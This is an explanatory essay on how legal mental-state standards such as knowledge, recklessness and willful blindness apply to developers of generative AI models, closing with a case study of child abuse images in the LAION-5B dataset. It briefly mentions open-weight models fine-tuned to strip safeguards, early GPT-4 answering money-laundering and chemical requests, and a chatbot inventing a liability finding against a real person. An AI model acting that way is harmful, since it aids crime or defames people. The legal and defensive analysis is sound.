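# Knowledge and intent standards for developers of general-purpose generative models

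## The mental states the law recognises and the steps in making a model

A generative model is a computer program that its developer has trained on a very large collection of examples to produce text, images, sound or video on request. A general-purpose model, such as those behind the chatbot ChatGPT or the image generator Stable Diffusion, can do many jobs that its developer never planned for, some of them illegal. The training collection may also contain material that the developer had no right to copy or even to possess. When either problem reaches a court, liability under most laws depends on both what the developer did and what it intended, knew or suspected at the time. Lawyers call this second element the mental state, or mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind".

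A company that downloads an illegal file may have committed a serious crime if it knew what the file was, and no crime if it didn't. The rules on knowledge are far older than computers and developed around people who held one object or helped one burglar. A developer may hold billions of files and serve millions of strangers, so it is often unclear what counts as "knowing".

### The Model Penal Code's ladder

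American criminal law long lacked an agreed vocabulary for mental states. Foster (2021), in *Mens Rea*, an overview for the US Congress, describes a federal commission that counted 78 different terms in Title 18 of the US Code, the main body of federal criminal law. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, a 1962 template for state legislatures, uses only four mental states and requires none for a small class of offences. Congress never adopted the Code, but by one count that Foster cites it influenced 34 state codes, and federal judges often borrow its definitions.

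The Code treats the conduct in an offence, the circumstances around it and any result separately. In a law against possessing illegal images, holding the file is the conduct, and what the picture shows is a circumstance. In homicide, the death is a result.

Purpose is the most culpable of these mental states. A person acts purposely toward a result when causing it is their "conscious object". A person acts knowingly when they are aware of the relevant circumstance or aware that a result is "practically certain" to follow, whether or not they want it. A reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. A negligent person fails to notice such a risk when they should have. The Code reserves criminal negligence for gross failures, while an ordinary civil lawsuit requires only a lack of reasonable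 care.

The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) illustrates four mental states with a drinking glass on a rooftop above a crowd. One customer throws the glass at a rival fan, hoping to hit them, and acts with purpose. Another drops it over the edge with no target in mind but almost sure that it will hit somebody, and acts with knowledge. A third leaves it on the ledge, aware that it may well fall, and is reckless. A fourth also leaves it there but doesn't consider that it might fall, though a reasonable person would have, and is negligent.

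Proof of a more culpable mental state always satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one. The difference between knowledge and recklessness is smallest when the question is whether some circumstance exists. The Code counts awareness of a "high probability" that it exists as knowledge and awareness of a "substantial risk" as recklessness. Foster reports that scholars have criticised this line as narrow and murky. The line matters particularly to developers because most of what they know about the contents of a web-sized dataset is a matter of probability.

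Strict liability requires no mental state. In *United States v. Balint* (1922), sellers of opium and coca products said they did not know that the law covered what they sold. The Supreme Court held that the government did not have to prove they knew, because Congress had meant dealers to find out "at [their] peril". Later decisions have confined such offences to limited circumstances. Foster explains that when a criminal statute does not mention a mental state, courts normally presume that Congress wanted one, usually knowledge. They make exceptions mainly for laws regulating dangerous goods and activities, and they consider how easily the defendant could have learned the facts and how heavy the penalty is.

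Most ordinary federal crimes require knowledge, while aiding and abetting and conspiracy generally require purpose. Recklessness is less common in federal criminal law, but it matters a good deal in cases about speech. A public figure who sues for defamation, for example, must show that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Negligence is the usual standard in civil injury law but is rare in federal criminal law, though Congress has applied it to some water pollution. Strict liability applies in civil claims over defective products, and the standard for direct copyright infringement is close to it. *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) notes that the copier must have meant to make the copy but need not have been aware of infringing.

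### Kinds of knowledge and kinds of liability

Suppose a researcher publishes a warning that a popular dataset contains illegal pictures, and a developer that uses the dataset never reads it. The developer lacks actual knowledge because it is not aware of the pictures. It may still have constructive knowledge, since some laws treat a person as knowing whatever a reasonable person in the same position would have known. Constructive knowledge is close to negligence and does not ordinarily satisfy a criminal statute that uses the word "knowingly". However, Foster reports that every federal appeals circuit lets willful blindness substitute for actual knowledge. A person is willfully blind if they believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it.

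A developer that copies several billion web pages can be sure that some of them break some law without knowing which. This is general knowledge, whereas specific knowledge concerns a particular file, user or act. After launch, the operator of a service with a hundred million users can likewise be all but certain that one of them will try to commit fraud this week, without knowing which one. Courts have required more than such general knowledge before holding one party responsible for another's wrong, even though the Code's "practically certain" test, read literally, might seem to cover that operator. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers on criminal liability and generative AI, relies on *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision on civil liability for terrorism, for the point that awareness of unlawful use on a platform is not enough.

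Under the Code, and under most federal statutes that use the word "knowingly", a defendant must know the facts that make the conduct criminal but need not know that it is a crime. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the government had to prove that a gun owner knew of the features that brought the weapon under federal registration law. "Willfully" often also requires awareness that the conduct is unlawful in some general sense, and for tax crimes it requires awareness of the actual legal duty. Just Security lists copyright among the fields where criminal law may require willfulness. If a developer knowingly copies books but sincerely believes the law allows it, the infringement may not be willful. Willfulness also matters in civil cases. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) gives the maximum statutory damages for willful infringement as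 $150,000 per work.

Finally, a person bears primary liability for committing a wrong and secondary liability for helping or encouraging someone else to commit it. Secondary liability usually requires a higher mental state. According to Just Security, to prove aiding and abetting, prosecutors must generally show that a person intentionally did something that furthered the crime, with the purpose of seeing it succeed. Developers face primary liability mainly over data, because they download and store it themselves, and secondary liability mainly over misuse, where a user commits the wrong. The same company may therefore be judged on what it knew about its dataset, but on its purpose when a customer misuses its model.

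### Where a developer learns things

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2023) divides the making of generative AI into eight stages, from the creation of the original works through dataset collection, training and deployment to the outputs and the adjustment of the model in response to them. Asking what the developer's staff learn at each stage helps in assessing liability.

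Developers begin by choosing sources of data. When a crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, visits millions of sites that no employee has seen, the staff know little beyond the rule it follows. An engineer who downloads a ready-made collection knows at least its name, who put it together and what its makers have published about it. A developer can therefore know a good deal about where its data came from but almost nothing about individual files.

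The size of the datasets explains much of this. MNIST, a set of 60,000 labelled images of handwritten digits that researchers once used as a standard test, has a documented origin for every image. ImageNet, with 15 million images, was small enough for people to curate by hand. LAION-5B, a dataset for training image generators, has billions of examples, and Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann write that practitioners have no effective or efficient way "to fully know" what datasets of this size contain. The word "fully" matters because a developer that cannot read everything in a dataset can still search it for something specific.

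Before training, engineers filter the data with automatic checks for duplicates, spam, pornography or personal details. They can also use hash matching, which compares each file's digital fingerprint with a list of fingerprints of known illegal files. If a filter removes ten thousand files, the developer has specific knowledge of those files. Its staff also learn something general about the source and about what the filter probably missed.

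Developers learn little about any one file during training. Software runs through the examples without anyone reading them and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. But a model can memorise parts of its training data and produce close copies, so an output in a later test may be the first sign that a certain book or photograph was in the collection.

Before releasing a model, a company tests it to learn what harmful output it can produce. Employees and outside specialists try to get such output from the model and record what worked. Their report shows that the company knew what the model could do, and when it knew, but not that it knew of any person who would use the model that way.

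After release, an operator can see prompts, outputs and account details, depending on what it chooses to record. It also receives reports from outsiders. For example, a copyright owner may list titles, a researcher may list web addresses, or a victim may identify an account. A single emailed report can turn the operator's general knowledge into specific knowledge, and the email's timestamp records when it was sent.

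A company may see only part of this. One may assemble a dataset, another train on it, a third fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller set of examples) and a fourth sell access to the result. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann connect this to the old "many hands" problem, the difficulty of finding a responsible party when many organisations have each contributed. Proving a mental state is even harder, because the company that has the warning may not be the one that acts.

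### Hosting a model and releasing its weights

A developer can keep a model's weights on its own computers and offer access as a service, or publish them for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls models whose weights are published open-weight models and notes that nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

A developer that hosts its model is also its operator and keeps considerable control over it after launch. It can update safety filters, revoke a user's access, monitor patterns of use, or shut the system down (*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, 2026). It can also check who its customers are (*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026). If the developer publishes the weights, it loses all of these powers over the downloaded copies. People can run the copies privately, alter them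 and pass them on, and according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the developer can no longer detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source.

Hosting a model tends to give the operator specific knowledge of misuse, and the operator can decide each day whether to keep serving a user. If a report on Monday identifies a user who is making illegal images, serving that user on Tuesday is a new act, committed with that knowledge. An operator might try to avoid such knowledge by keeping no records, but because it could still have found out, it could be argued that it had constructive knowledge or was willfully blind.

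For a developer that publishes weights, the decisive act is the release, and a court would look mainly at what the company knew by then. The company will seldom have known of a particular wrongdoer. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, so the company can hardly deny general knowledge of misuse. A rule based on specific knowledge will therefore tend to favour the developer that sees less. A rule based on whether the release created a foreseeable and unreasonable risk may instead count against that developer, because it gave up its means of correcting mistakes.

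### The people behind the model

When one of these rules requires a mental state, a court must look for it in the staff who chose the data, read the test results or approved the release, and in the company they work for, not in the model. The Model Penal Code defines "person" to include human beings and, where relevant, corporations and unincorporated associations, but does not mention software. Engineers say that a model "learns" or "memorises", but Cooper and colleagues stress that these are technical terms for measurable properties and imply no intent.

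That leaves harms that nobody at the company intended or knew about. For example, a chatbot can produce a false accusation against a real person that would be defamation if a journalist had written it. At the workshop that Cooper and colleagues describe, one participant suggested borrowing *respondeat superior*, the doctrine that makes an employer liable for an employee's wrongs at work, and treating the model as the employee and its user as the employer. Another participant pointed out that the employer is liable only if the employee has committed a wrong, which for many wrongs again depends on what the employee intended.

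Ayres and Balkin, who both teach law at Yale, propose that the law stop looking for a mental state. They describe AI programs as "risky agents without intentions" and want the law to treat them in two ways it already treats people and companies. It can ascribe an intention to a program by presuming that it intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Or it can apply an objective standard, which compares conduct with what a reasonable person would have done and ignores what the defendant actually thought. Where a human defendant would be liable only for purpose, knowledge or recklessness, those who design, maintain and deploy an AI program would have to act reasonably. Stricter standards that already apply to people, such as strict liability or a trustee's heightened duties, would also apply to AI.

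For defamation, this treats the developer as the maker of a possibly defective product rather than as a kind of author. The developer would have to choose training material with reasonable care, test the model, filter harmful output and respond to new problems. For copyright, Ayres and Balkin would make reasonable precautions a condition of fair use, the defence that permits some unlicensed copying. A developer might have to block outputs that closely match training works and remove material when a rights holder asks. Ayres and Balkin point to a similar structure in a bill that Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner introduced in December 2023. The bill would impose strict liability for certain securities violations involving AI unless the defendant had taken reasonable steps to prevent them.

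The main objection is that mental-state rules protect lawful speech. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about online threats, the Supreme Court required proof that the speaker had some subjective awareness of the threatening nature of the messages. Justice Elena Kagan explained that people otherwise censor themselves because they are unsure where the legal line falls, fear that a court will make a mistake, or dread the cost of a lawsuit. Ayres and Balkin answer that a program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. That is true of the program, but they also insist that the real parties in interest are the people and companies behind it, who can be frightened. If a developer risks a negligence suit whenever its chatbot discusses a politician's criminal record, the easiest solution is to make the chatbot refuse the subject, even when its answers would be accurate.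 A small developer may decide not to release a model at all.

Ayres and Balkin partly anticipate this. They note that readers' interest in hearing a statement does not excuse a malicious defamer, so users' interest in AI output should not bring in a subjective standard either. The comparison shows that listeners' rights do not eliminate liability, but it does not address accurate speech that a cautious developer blocks. Their safe harbour is a better answer, because a developer with a known list of precautions may have less to fear than one that must guess how a jury will read its internal emails. The proposal is strongest for civil claims over what a model produces. It is much weaker for crimes, where the Supreme Court has "long been reluctant" to infer a negligence standard, as Foster quotes. In *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), the Court read a statute on distributing sexual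 images of minors to require knowledge that the people shown were minors, partly to protect lawful speech.

### One dataset, four states of knowledge

The table concerns a hypothetical developer that downloads two billion images from the open web, trains an image generator on them and keeps the collection on its servers for a year. A handful of the images are child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Later, a stranger uses the model to make new illegal images. The developer's conduct is the same in every row, and only the information it has changes. The negligence column assumes that the developer's use of the files harmed a victim to whom it owed a duty of care.

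| What the developer knew | Strict liability for holding the files | Negligence | Crime of knowing possession | Aiding and abetting the later user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and a careful developer would have known nothing either | Liable | Not liable | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Nothing, but it had missed a published warning that a careful developer would have read | Liable | Liable | Not guilty | Not guilty |
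| That collections of this kind usually contain some such files, but not which ones | Liable | Liable if a careful developer would have searched | Disputed | Not guilty |
| Which files they were and what they showed | Liable | Liable | Guilty | Not guilty without a purpose of helping the crime |

The strict liability column is hypothetical for these images, because the federal possession offence requires knowledge. For pirated novels, the column would be close to actual law, because direct copyright infringement requires no knowledge of wrongdoing, although the developer could still plead fair use.

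The last column hardly changes because the table's rows differ in what the developer knew, while aiding and abetting requires purpose. Even a developer that knew of every illegal file in its collection might not have wanted a stranger to make more. Its knowledge could still be evidence of purpose. If it kept the files to attract customers who wanted such pictures, a jury might infer the required purpose.

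The year the files spent on the servers matters for possession. The Model Penal Code treats possession as an act if the possessor knowingly obtained the thing, or was aware of controlling it for long enough to have got rid of it. A developer that deleted the files within hours of first learning of them would have a good defence under that wording. The developer in the third row has a harder argument to make. The Code counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge of "a particular fact", unless the person actually believes the fact to be untrue. A prosecutor would say the fact is that the collection contains illegal images, which the developer thought very likely. The defence would say the fact is that a particular image is illegal, and that the probability of this was close to zero for any one of the two billion images.

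## When a company counts as knowing something

A court may treat a company as having known about an illegal file or a criminal user even if nobody in charge knew. It may do so when managers took care not to find out, when one employee knew and told nobody, or when several employees each knew a part. Judges worked out the rules for these situations in cases about drug couriers, kitchen appliances and banks, and they don't always fit a company that trains models.

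### Deliberate ignorance

A stranger in a Tijuana bar offered a man named Jewell $100 to drive a car into the United States. The car had 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. Jewell testified that he hadn't known the drugs were there. Some of the evidence suggested that this was true, but only because he knew of the compartment, had good reason to suspect what was in it and chose not to find out.

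In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), the trial judge told the jury that it could convict Jewell even if he was unaware of the marijuana, provided that his ignorance came "solely and entirely" from a conscious purpose to avoid the truth. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the conviction. Judge Browning, writing for the majority, reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and that people ordinarily say they "know" things they are less than certain of. He also thought that drug traffickers would exploit any rule that required positive knowledge.

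Judge Anthony Kennedy, writing for the four judges who dissented from Browning's opinion, imagined a child whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package on holiday in Mexico. The child may decide to take it home without learning what is inside, but he is innocent unless he is aware of a high probability that it contains drugs. The trial judge had not told the jury about the high-probability requirement, or that it had to acquit Jewell if he actually believed there were no drugs in the car. The current model jury instruction in the same circuit, the Ninth Circuit's *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, includes both points and rules out convicting someone who was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish".

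The US Supreme Court stated the modern test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a civil case. SEB, a French manufacturer, held a US patent on a deep fryer that stays cool on the outside. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech, was developing fryers for the American company Sunbeam. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for conflicting patents but didn't tell the lawyer that it had copied SEB's fryer. The lawyer failed to find SEB's patent and wrote a favourable opinion.

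SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing Sunbeam and others to infringe SEB's patent. Inducement requires knowledge that the induced sales infringe a patent. Pentalpha replied that it had not known of the patent until April 1998, when it heard that SEB was suing Sunbeam. The Court held that willful blindness can substitute for knowledge. To be willfully blind, a defendant must subjectively believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

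The lower court had required only that Pentalpha deliberately disregard a known risk that SEB had a patent. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this test because a "known risk" is less than a high probability, and because indifference involves no active effort to stay ignorant. Awareness of a risk amounts only to recklessness. Pentalpha still lost because its chief executive, who was named as an inventor on many US patents, knew that a fryer made for a foreign market would probably carry no US patent markings, and Justice Samuel Alito could think of no motive for keeping the lawyer in the dark except to prepare "a claim of plausible deniability".

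Kennedy, by then a Supreme Court justice, dissented alone. He thought willful blindness was not knowledge, and that how wrong it is may depend on a person's reasons for it. His example was a defence lawyer who avoids learning that a client is lying in the witness box. Developers may also have respectable reasons for not looking, such as protecting their users' privacy, and the majority's test leaves unclear how much those reasons count.

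### What the developer has to suspect

Jewell and Pentalpha each suspected a problem with one object, whereas a developer usually suspects that a collection contains some illegal items. If one image in a million on the open web is illegal, a random collection of two billion would contain about 2,000 illegal images, but the probability that any given image is illegal would be only 0.0001 per cent.

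In *Jewell*, all the judges agreed that a courier need not know which illegal drug the car contains. A prosecutor could argue that, similarly, a developer need not know which file in its dataset is illegal. But by that reasoning, everyone who runs a search engine or large web archive has known of its illegal contents since the day it opened. Courts that have refused to treat general awareness of misuse as knowledge seem unlikely to accept this argument.

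It would make more sense to ask about the smallest group of files that the developer had reason to single out. If a classifier flags 500 images and about nine in ten of its flags are usually correct, each of the 500 is probably illegal. An engineer who dismisses that list without looking at it is in much the same position as Jewell. A warning that names one website as a source of illegal material would narrow the group in a similar way. A warning about a whole dataset, such as researchers gave early on about the LAION image datasets, is harder to classify.

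A developer that honestly believed its filter had removed every illegal file would have a defence, even if that belief was unreasonable. That defence becomes hard to maintain once the developer's own engineers have measured how much the filter misses.

### Avoiding the answer and failing to ask

After *Global-Tech*, a developer that merely fails to investigate is not willfully blind. The distinction is narrow, however, because Jewell only left a compartment shut. Browning quotes the British scholar Glanville Williams, who would treat someone as knowing if they become suspicious and then deliberately ask no further questions because they want to remain ignorant. One of the appeals decisions that the U.S. Supreme Court listed as broadly agreeing with its test treated an intentional failure to investigate as enough. An omission can apparently count as willful blindness if someone chose it to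 avoid knowing.

By this standard, a developer's failure to scan its data proves little by itself. The developer may not have thought of it, may have found it too expensive, or may have been deterred by the legal risks of scanning for CSAM. The failure would be stronger evidence that the company knew if an engineer had proposed a scan and explained what it would probably find, and a manager had refused for exactly that reason.

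Switching off logs is a positive act, so whether it suggests deliberate ignorance depends on the company's timing and motive. A company that has never stored prompts, for privacy reasons, has a good defense, but one that stops storing them a week after its first serious abuse report does not. Many companies will have mixed motives. The *Jewell* instruction required the wish to avoid the truth to be the only cause of the ignorance, but the current Ninth Circuit wording requires only that the defendant "deliberately avoided learning the truth".

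Telling staff not to write things down is different, because people who receive that instruction usually know the awkward fact already. A court may then not need to rely on willful blindness. Even Kennedy, in his *Global-Tech* dissent, accepted that attempts to eliminate evidence of knowledge may justify inferring that the person knew. The closest parallel to Pentalpha would be a developer that hires a lawyer or auditor to approve a dataset but conceals its source from them.

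A company's limits on what it reports can also be evidence of purpose. Just Security describes the indictment of managers of Backpage, a classified-advertising site that the US government shut down in 2018. Prosecutors alleged, among other things, that the site artificially capped the number of child-exploitation alerts it sent to the national clearinghouse for such reports.

### From the employee to the company

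A corporation acts and knows things only through people. In *New York Central v. United States* (1909), as Just Security recounts, the Supreme Court held that a company can commit a crime through an employee who acts within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Courts attribute employees' knowledge to the company in a similar way. If a content moderator opens an abuse report and recognises an illegal image, the company may have actual knowledge of that image from then on, even if the moderator forgets to tell anyone.

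It is harder to decide what a company knows when nobody in it knows enough. *United States v. Bank of New England* (Bownes, 1987) concerned a bank customer, James McDonough. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, he handed a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. Banks had to report cash withdrawals above that amount, but the Bank of New England reported none of McDonough's until May 1985, shortly after a grand jury subpoena.

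The trial judge told the jury to add up what the employees knew. If one employee knows one part of the reporting requirement, a second knows another and a third knows the rest, the judge said, "the bank knows them all". The bank objected that this would convict it for poor internal communication. Bownes answered that large corporations divide both work and knowledge among their employees, so the instruction was "not only proper but necessary".

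The jury still had to find that the bank acted willfully, for which the judge required either an employee who willfully failed to file a report or "flagrant organizational indifference" by the bank. There was evidence of both. A former teller testified that a head teller had knowingly skipped a report because McDonough was "a good customer". The jury acquitted the head teller and McDonough and convicted the bank on all 31 remaining counts. The case is weaker support for adding up employees' fragments of knowledge than its reputation suggests, because by the former teller's account at least one person at the bank knew all the relevant facts.

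The D.C. Circuit (2010), a federal appeals court in Washington, rejected the same method in a case about fraud on the government. Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) was advising the US nuclear regulator on recycling radioactive material while also working for companies with an interest in the outcome. Its contracts required it to disclose such conflicts. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which defines knowledge to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard. The trial judge told the jury to combine everything SAIC's employees knew into "one collective pool of information", and the jury found against the company.

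The appeals court vacated the fraud verdict. Under the jury instruction, jurors could have found that SAIC knew its claims were false even if no employee knew about both the contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. The court described this as liability for "negligence or mistake by another name". It had held in an earlier case that separate careless acts by employees do not amount to a wrongful corporate intent.

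The D.C. Circuit distinguished *Bank of New England* by saying that intent in that case had depended on specific employees. That is a generous reading, since the jury could also have relied on the bank's indifference as an organisation. More usefully, the court said that if a company's structure prevented it from learning the truth, a plaintiff may be able to prove deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard from the structure itself, without combining what different employees knew.

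Suppose an engineer at a developer knows that the company downloaded books from a website, and a lawyer in another department knows that the site distributes pirated copies. Under the *Bank of New England* instruction, the company knows that it downloaded from a pirate site. Under the *SAIC* approach, a plaintiff would need someone who knew both facts, or evidence that the company had deliberately or recklessly kept its engineers and lawyers apart. Where a law requires purpose, combining the two employees' knowledge helps a plaintiff even less, because neither wanted anything illegal to happen.

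### The records a developer creates

Much of the proof is likely to come from the developer's own files, including records of red-teaming, the search for harmful output before release. The developer may publish some of the results in a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and risks. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, take examples from OpenAI's card for GPT-4. The company's safety team found that early versions readily answered requests about laundering money undetected or making a dangerous chemical at home. After publishing that in March 2023, OpenAI could hardly have called such answers unforeseeable, though the card was also evidence that the company had looked for the problem.

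A company's response to an abuse report can matter as much as the report. In *Bank of New England*, the last withdrawal charged was in July 1984. In August, investigators told the branch manager that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable, but the bank filed nothing until the following May. Bownes allowed the jury to use that delay as evidence of the bank's state of mind during the earlier period. A developer that ignores an abuse report may therefore make it easier to prove its state of mind before the report.

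Usage logs record what happened on a service but not whether anyone at the company noticed. To prove actual knowledge, a plaintiff needs evidence beyond the log entry, such as an alert that reached an employee's inbox or a support ticket that someone closed.

Staff messages come closest to showing what people believed. Authors suing Meta, for example, obtained employees' discussions of pirated books. Even gossip can count as evidence. In *United States v. Bank of New England*, bank employees had speculated that a customer named McDonough was a bookmaker. Because nobody had followed up on their suspicions, Judge Bownes counted them towards a finding of flagrant indifference. An engineer's half-joking message that a dataset "can't possibly be legal" might be used in the same way.

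### Treating the model's contents as knowledge

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, would also use the AI system itself as evidence, without making it a legal person. They propose that courts treat a system's goals as a proxy for human intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight and its safety features as a proxy for care, and so trace fault to the people who built or used it. For example, if engineers reward a model for getting around copyright protections, the reward function (the formula that scores its behaviour during training) would be evidence of specific intent. A goal of maximising engagement "at all costs" would suggest recklessness or negligence instead. This part of the proposal is fairly conventional, because a person wrote the reward function and can be questioned about it.

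Mukherjee and Chang would attribute constructive knowledge to developers from two sources. The first is the system's own risk assessments, such as a logged warning or a safety filter's score for a request. The second is "embedded knowledge", their term for the facts and patterns a model has absorbed from its training data. They argue that a developer that trains a model on documents describing a risk cannot later claim ignorance of that risk, but they concede that courts would have to work out how far this argument extends.

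The legal support for this view comes mainly from product liability, where American law treats a seller as knowing what reasonable testing would reveal. Support also comes from *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which Judge Learned Hand observed that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt available safety devices, in that case radios that would have let tugboats hear storm warnings. On this view, a developer that ignores its own logs is in a worse position than the tugboat operators, because it already has the warning.

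Unread logs can reasonably support an argument that a company was negligent. If a filter repeatedly flags one account for attempted fraud, a jury may well conclude that a careful operator would have looked. The number and reliability of the flags matter, since a filter that raises a million alerts a day, most of them false, gives no useful warning. An unread alert is still not actual knowledge, though a manager who guessed what the alerts showed and ordered staff not to open them might be willfully blind.

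The argument for embedded knowledge is much weaker, because storing a fact in a model's weights does not make any employee aware of it. Mukherjee and Chang describe training as "functionally a form of research", but people do research to read the findings, and nobody reads a model's weights. Similarly, a company does not know everything in the encyclopaedias on its shelves; at most, it could look things up if it had a reason to.

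Models are also unreliable sources, including about themselves. Henderson and colleagues report that a version of ChatGPT falsely stated that one of them, Mark Lemley, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. They suggest that it may have associated him with the subject because he has written academic articles about it. If everything a model can produce counted as its developer's knowledge, OpenAI would have "known" of a finding against Lemley that was never made. Even if the training data included accurate text about copyright law, no one could learn from that text which other files in the collection infringe copyright.

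Mukherjee and Chang compare their approach to the collective-knowledge doctrine, but the court in *Bank of New England* combined what human employees had learned at work. The D.C. Circuit refused to combine even employees' knowledge under a statute that covers reckless disregard. Embedded knowledge might help show what a careful developer should have investigated, but it should not satisfy a criminal law that uses the word "knowingly".

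### The penalty for testing

Two hypothetical developers have equally dangerous models. One spends six months on red-teaming and writes a report showing that its model gives workable instructions for a particular fraud. The other runs no tests. Criminals then use both models to commit that fraud. If liability depends on actual knowledge, a plaintiff suing the first developer can use that report as evidence, while the second developer can truthfully deny knowing about the risk. A recklessness standard has the same problem because it also requires awareness of the risk.

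Henderson and colleagues urge courts and lawmakers to consider the technical incentives they create when they decide who is liable for AI output. They oppose both broad immunity and broad liability, and want the law to encourage specific investments in safer models. They also stress that no available fix for harmful output is easy or perfect. This makes the problem worse for a developer that tests, because it will learn of dangers it can reduce but not remove. If it still releases the model, it will have a written record of the remaining risk.

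The penalty for testing is easy to exaggerate, because a red-team report normally gives a company only general knowledge, which is rarely enough to make it responsible for a stranger's crime. A record of testing can also help the company's defence. Just Security advises companies that being able to show a commitment to risk assessment is their best protection, and warns that those that suppress internal warnings may face criminal liability. The incentive to stay ignorant is probably strongest where looking would identify particular illegal files or users, because many statutes require that specific knowledge for liability.

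The doctrine of willful blindness limits the use of ignorance as a defense. It applies to a manager who cancels a test for fear of what it will show, but not to a start-up that never considered testing or wrongly believed its model was harmless, however careless the start-up was.

A duty to test would catch both. Negligence law can already impose one, and the product-liability rule about reasonable testing has much the same effect. Under either rule, the second developer gains nothing from its ignorance. Some newer statutes go further and require safety reports. The False Claims Act is a compromise that other laws could copy. According to the Senate report that the D.C. Circuit quotes, Congress wanted to catch "ostrich-like" conduct in large corporations while imposing only a "limited duty to inquire". It is difficult to decide how much testing is enough, since a requirement that suits OpenAI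 could be impossible for a university laboratory to meet.

Lawmakers could instead protect developers that test in good faith. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 is a partial model. It stops plaintiffs from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, partly so that defendants will not be afraid to make them. The rule does not cover a test report written before the harm occurred. Extending it to all such reports would be a mistake, because a company could then discover a serious danger, release the model unchanged and keep the evidence from the jury. A better rule would protect only developers that responded reasonably to what they found. Developers most need some protection where the search itself may be illegal, as it can be when they look for CSAM in their own training data.

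## Child abuse images in the LAION datasets

LAION, the Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network, is a German non-profit that publishes free datasets for training image models. It released LAION-400M, with about 413 million entries, in 2021 and LAION-5B, with about 5.85 billion, in 2022. Developers trained the Stable Diffusion image generators on parts of LAION-5B. In December 2023, David Thiel of Stanford University reported that LAION-5B contained links to more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse. The case is unusually well documented because LAION published its data, described its filters and discussed the problem in public chats.

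### A list of links

LAION-5B is a list of web addresses for images, not a collection of the images themselves. Each entry also includes the caption that a web page attached to the image and details such as its dimensions and an estimate of whether it is pornographic. LAION took the addresses from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web. Thiel called the dataset "just a giant blob of metadata" in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. To train on it, a developer runs a program that downloads the images from their addresses. Because links stop working over time, a developer that uses the list later will miss some images that an earlier one saved.

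While making the list, LAION's software had to download each picture to check that the caption matched it. According to *Questions, answered*, a page on its website, LAION then discarded all the photos. However, *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (Schuhmann, 2021), the announcement of the smaller dataset, mentions a 10-terabyte version with the images included, "for internal use". LAION usually describes its datasets as links only, which is therefore accurate for what it published but not for everything it held.

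Schuhmann also describes LAION's filters, which used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, to tag each picture as "NSFW" (pornographic or otherwise unsafe for work), "unsure" or "unlikely". LAION dropped pictures tagged "NSFW" or "unsure" if their captions contained words about children, and then used CLIP to look for children in the pictures themselves. Thiel told Hendrix that the filter relied partly on legal terms such as "underaged", which people who post abuse images do not use and which an image model cannot recognise. He thought a child-safety organisation could have helped LAION remove every known abuse image while it was building the dataset.

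### Thiel's search

Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, began investigating in September 2023 after a tip. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), the AI researcher Alex Champandard had found an entry whose Spanish caption appeared to describe child exploitation. The sample Thiel received produced no matches with known abuse images, but it prompted him to work out how to search the whole dataset.

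Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, relied on fingerprints and outside reviewers because his team had no legal permission to view the images. He started with the entries that LAION's own classifier had scored as most likely to be pornographic and sent their URLs to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft hash-matching service that fetches the pictures. PhotoDNA uses perceptual fingerprints, which still match if someone has resized or slightly altered a picture. Staff at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, who may lawfully view such images, then reviewed the matches, rejected false ones and noted the pictures in which they could not judge a person's age.

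Thiel then used the confirmed images to find others. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents what a picture shows, and pictures of similar things have similar embeddings. For each confirmed image, he found the entries with the closest embeddings, its nearest neighbours, and sent those to PhotoDNA too. In one segment of the dataset, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*, 27 matches led to 2,773 neighbours, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA matched 88 of them, which were copies of 43 different pictures, some of which appeared up to eight times.

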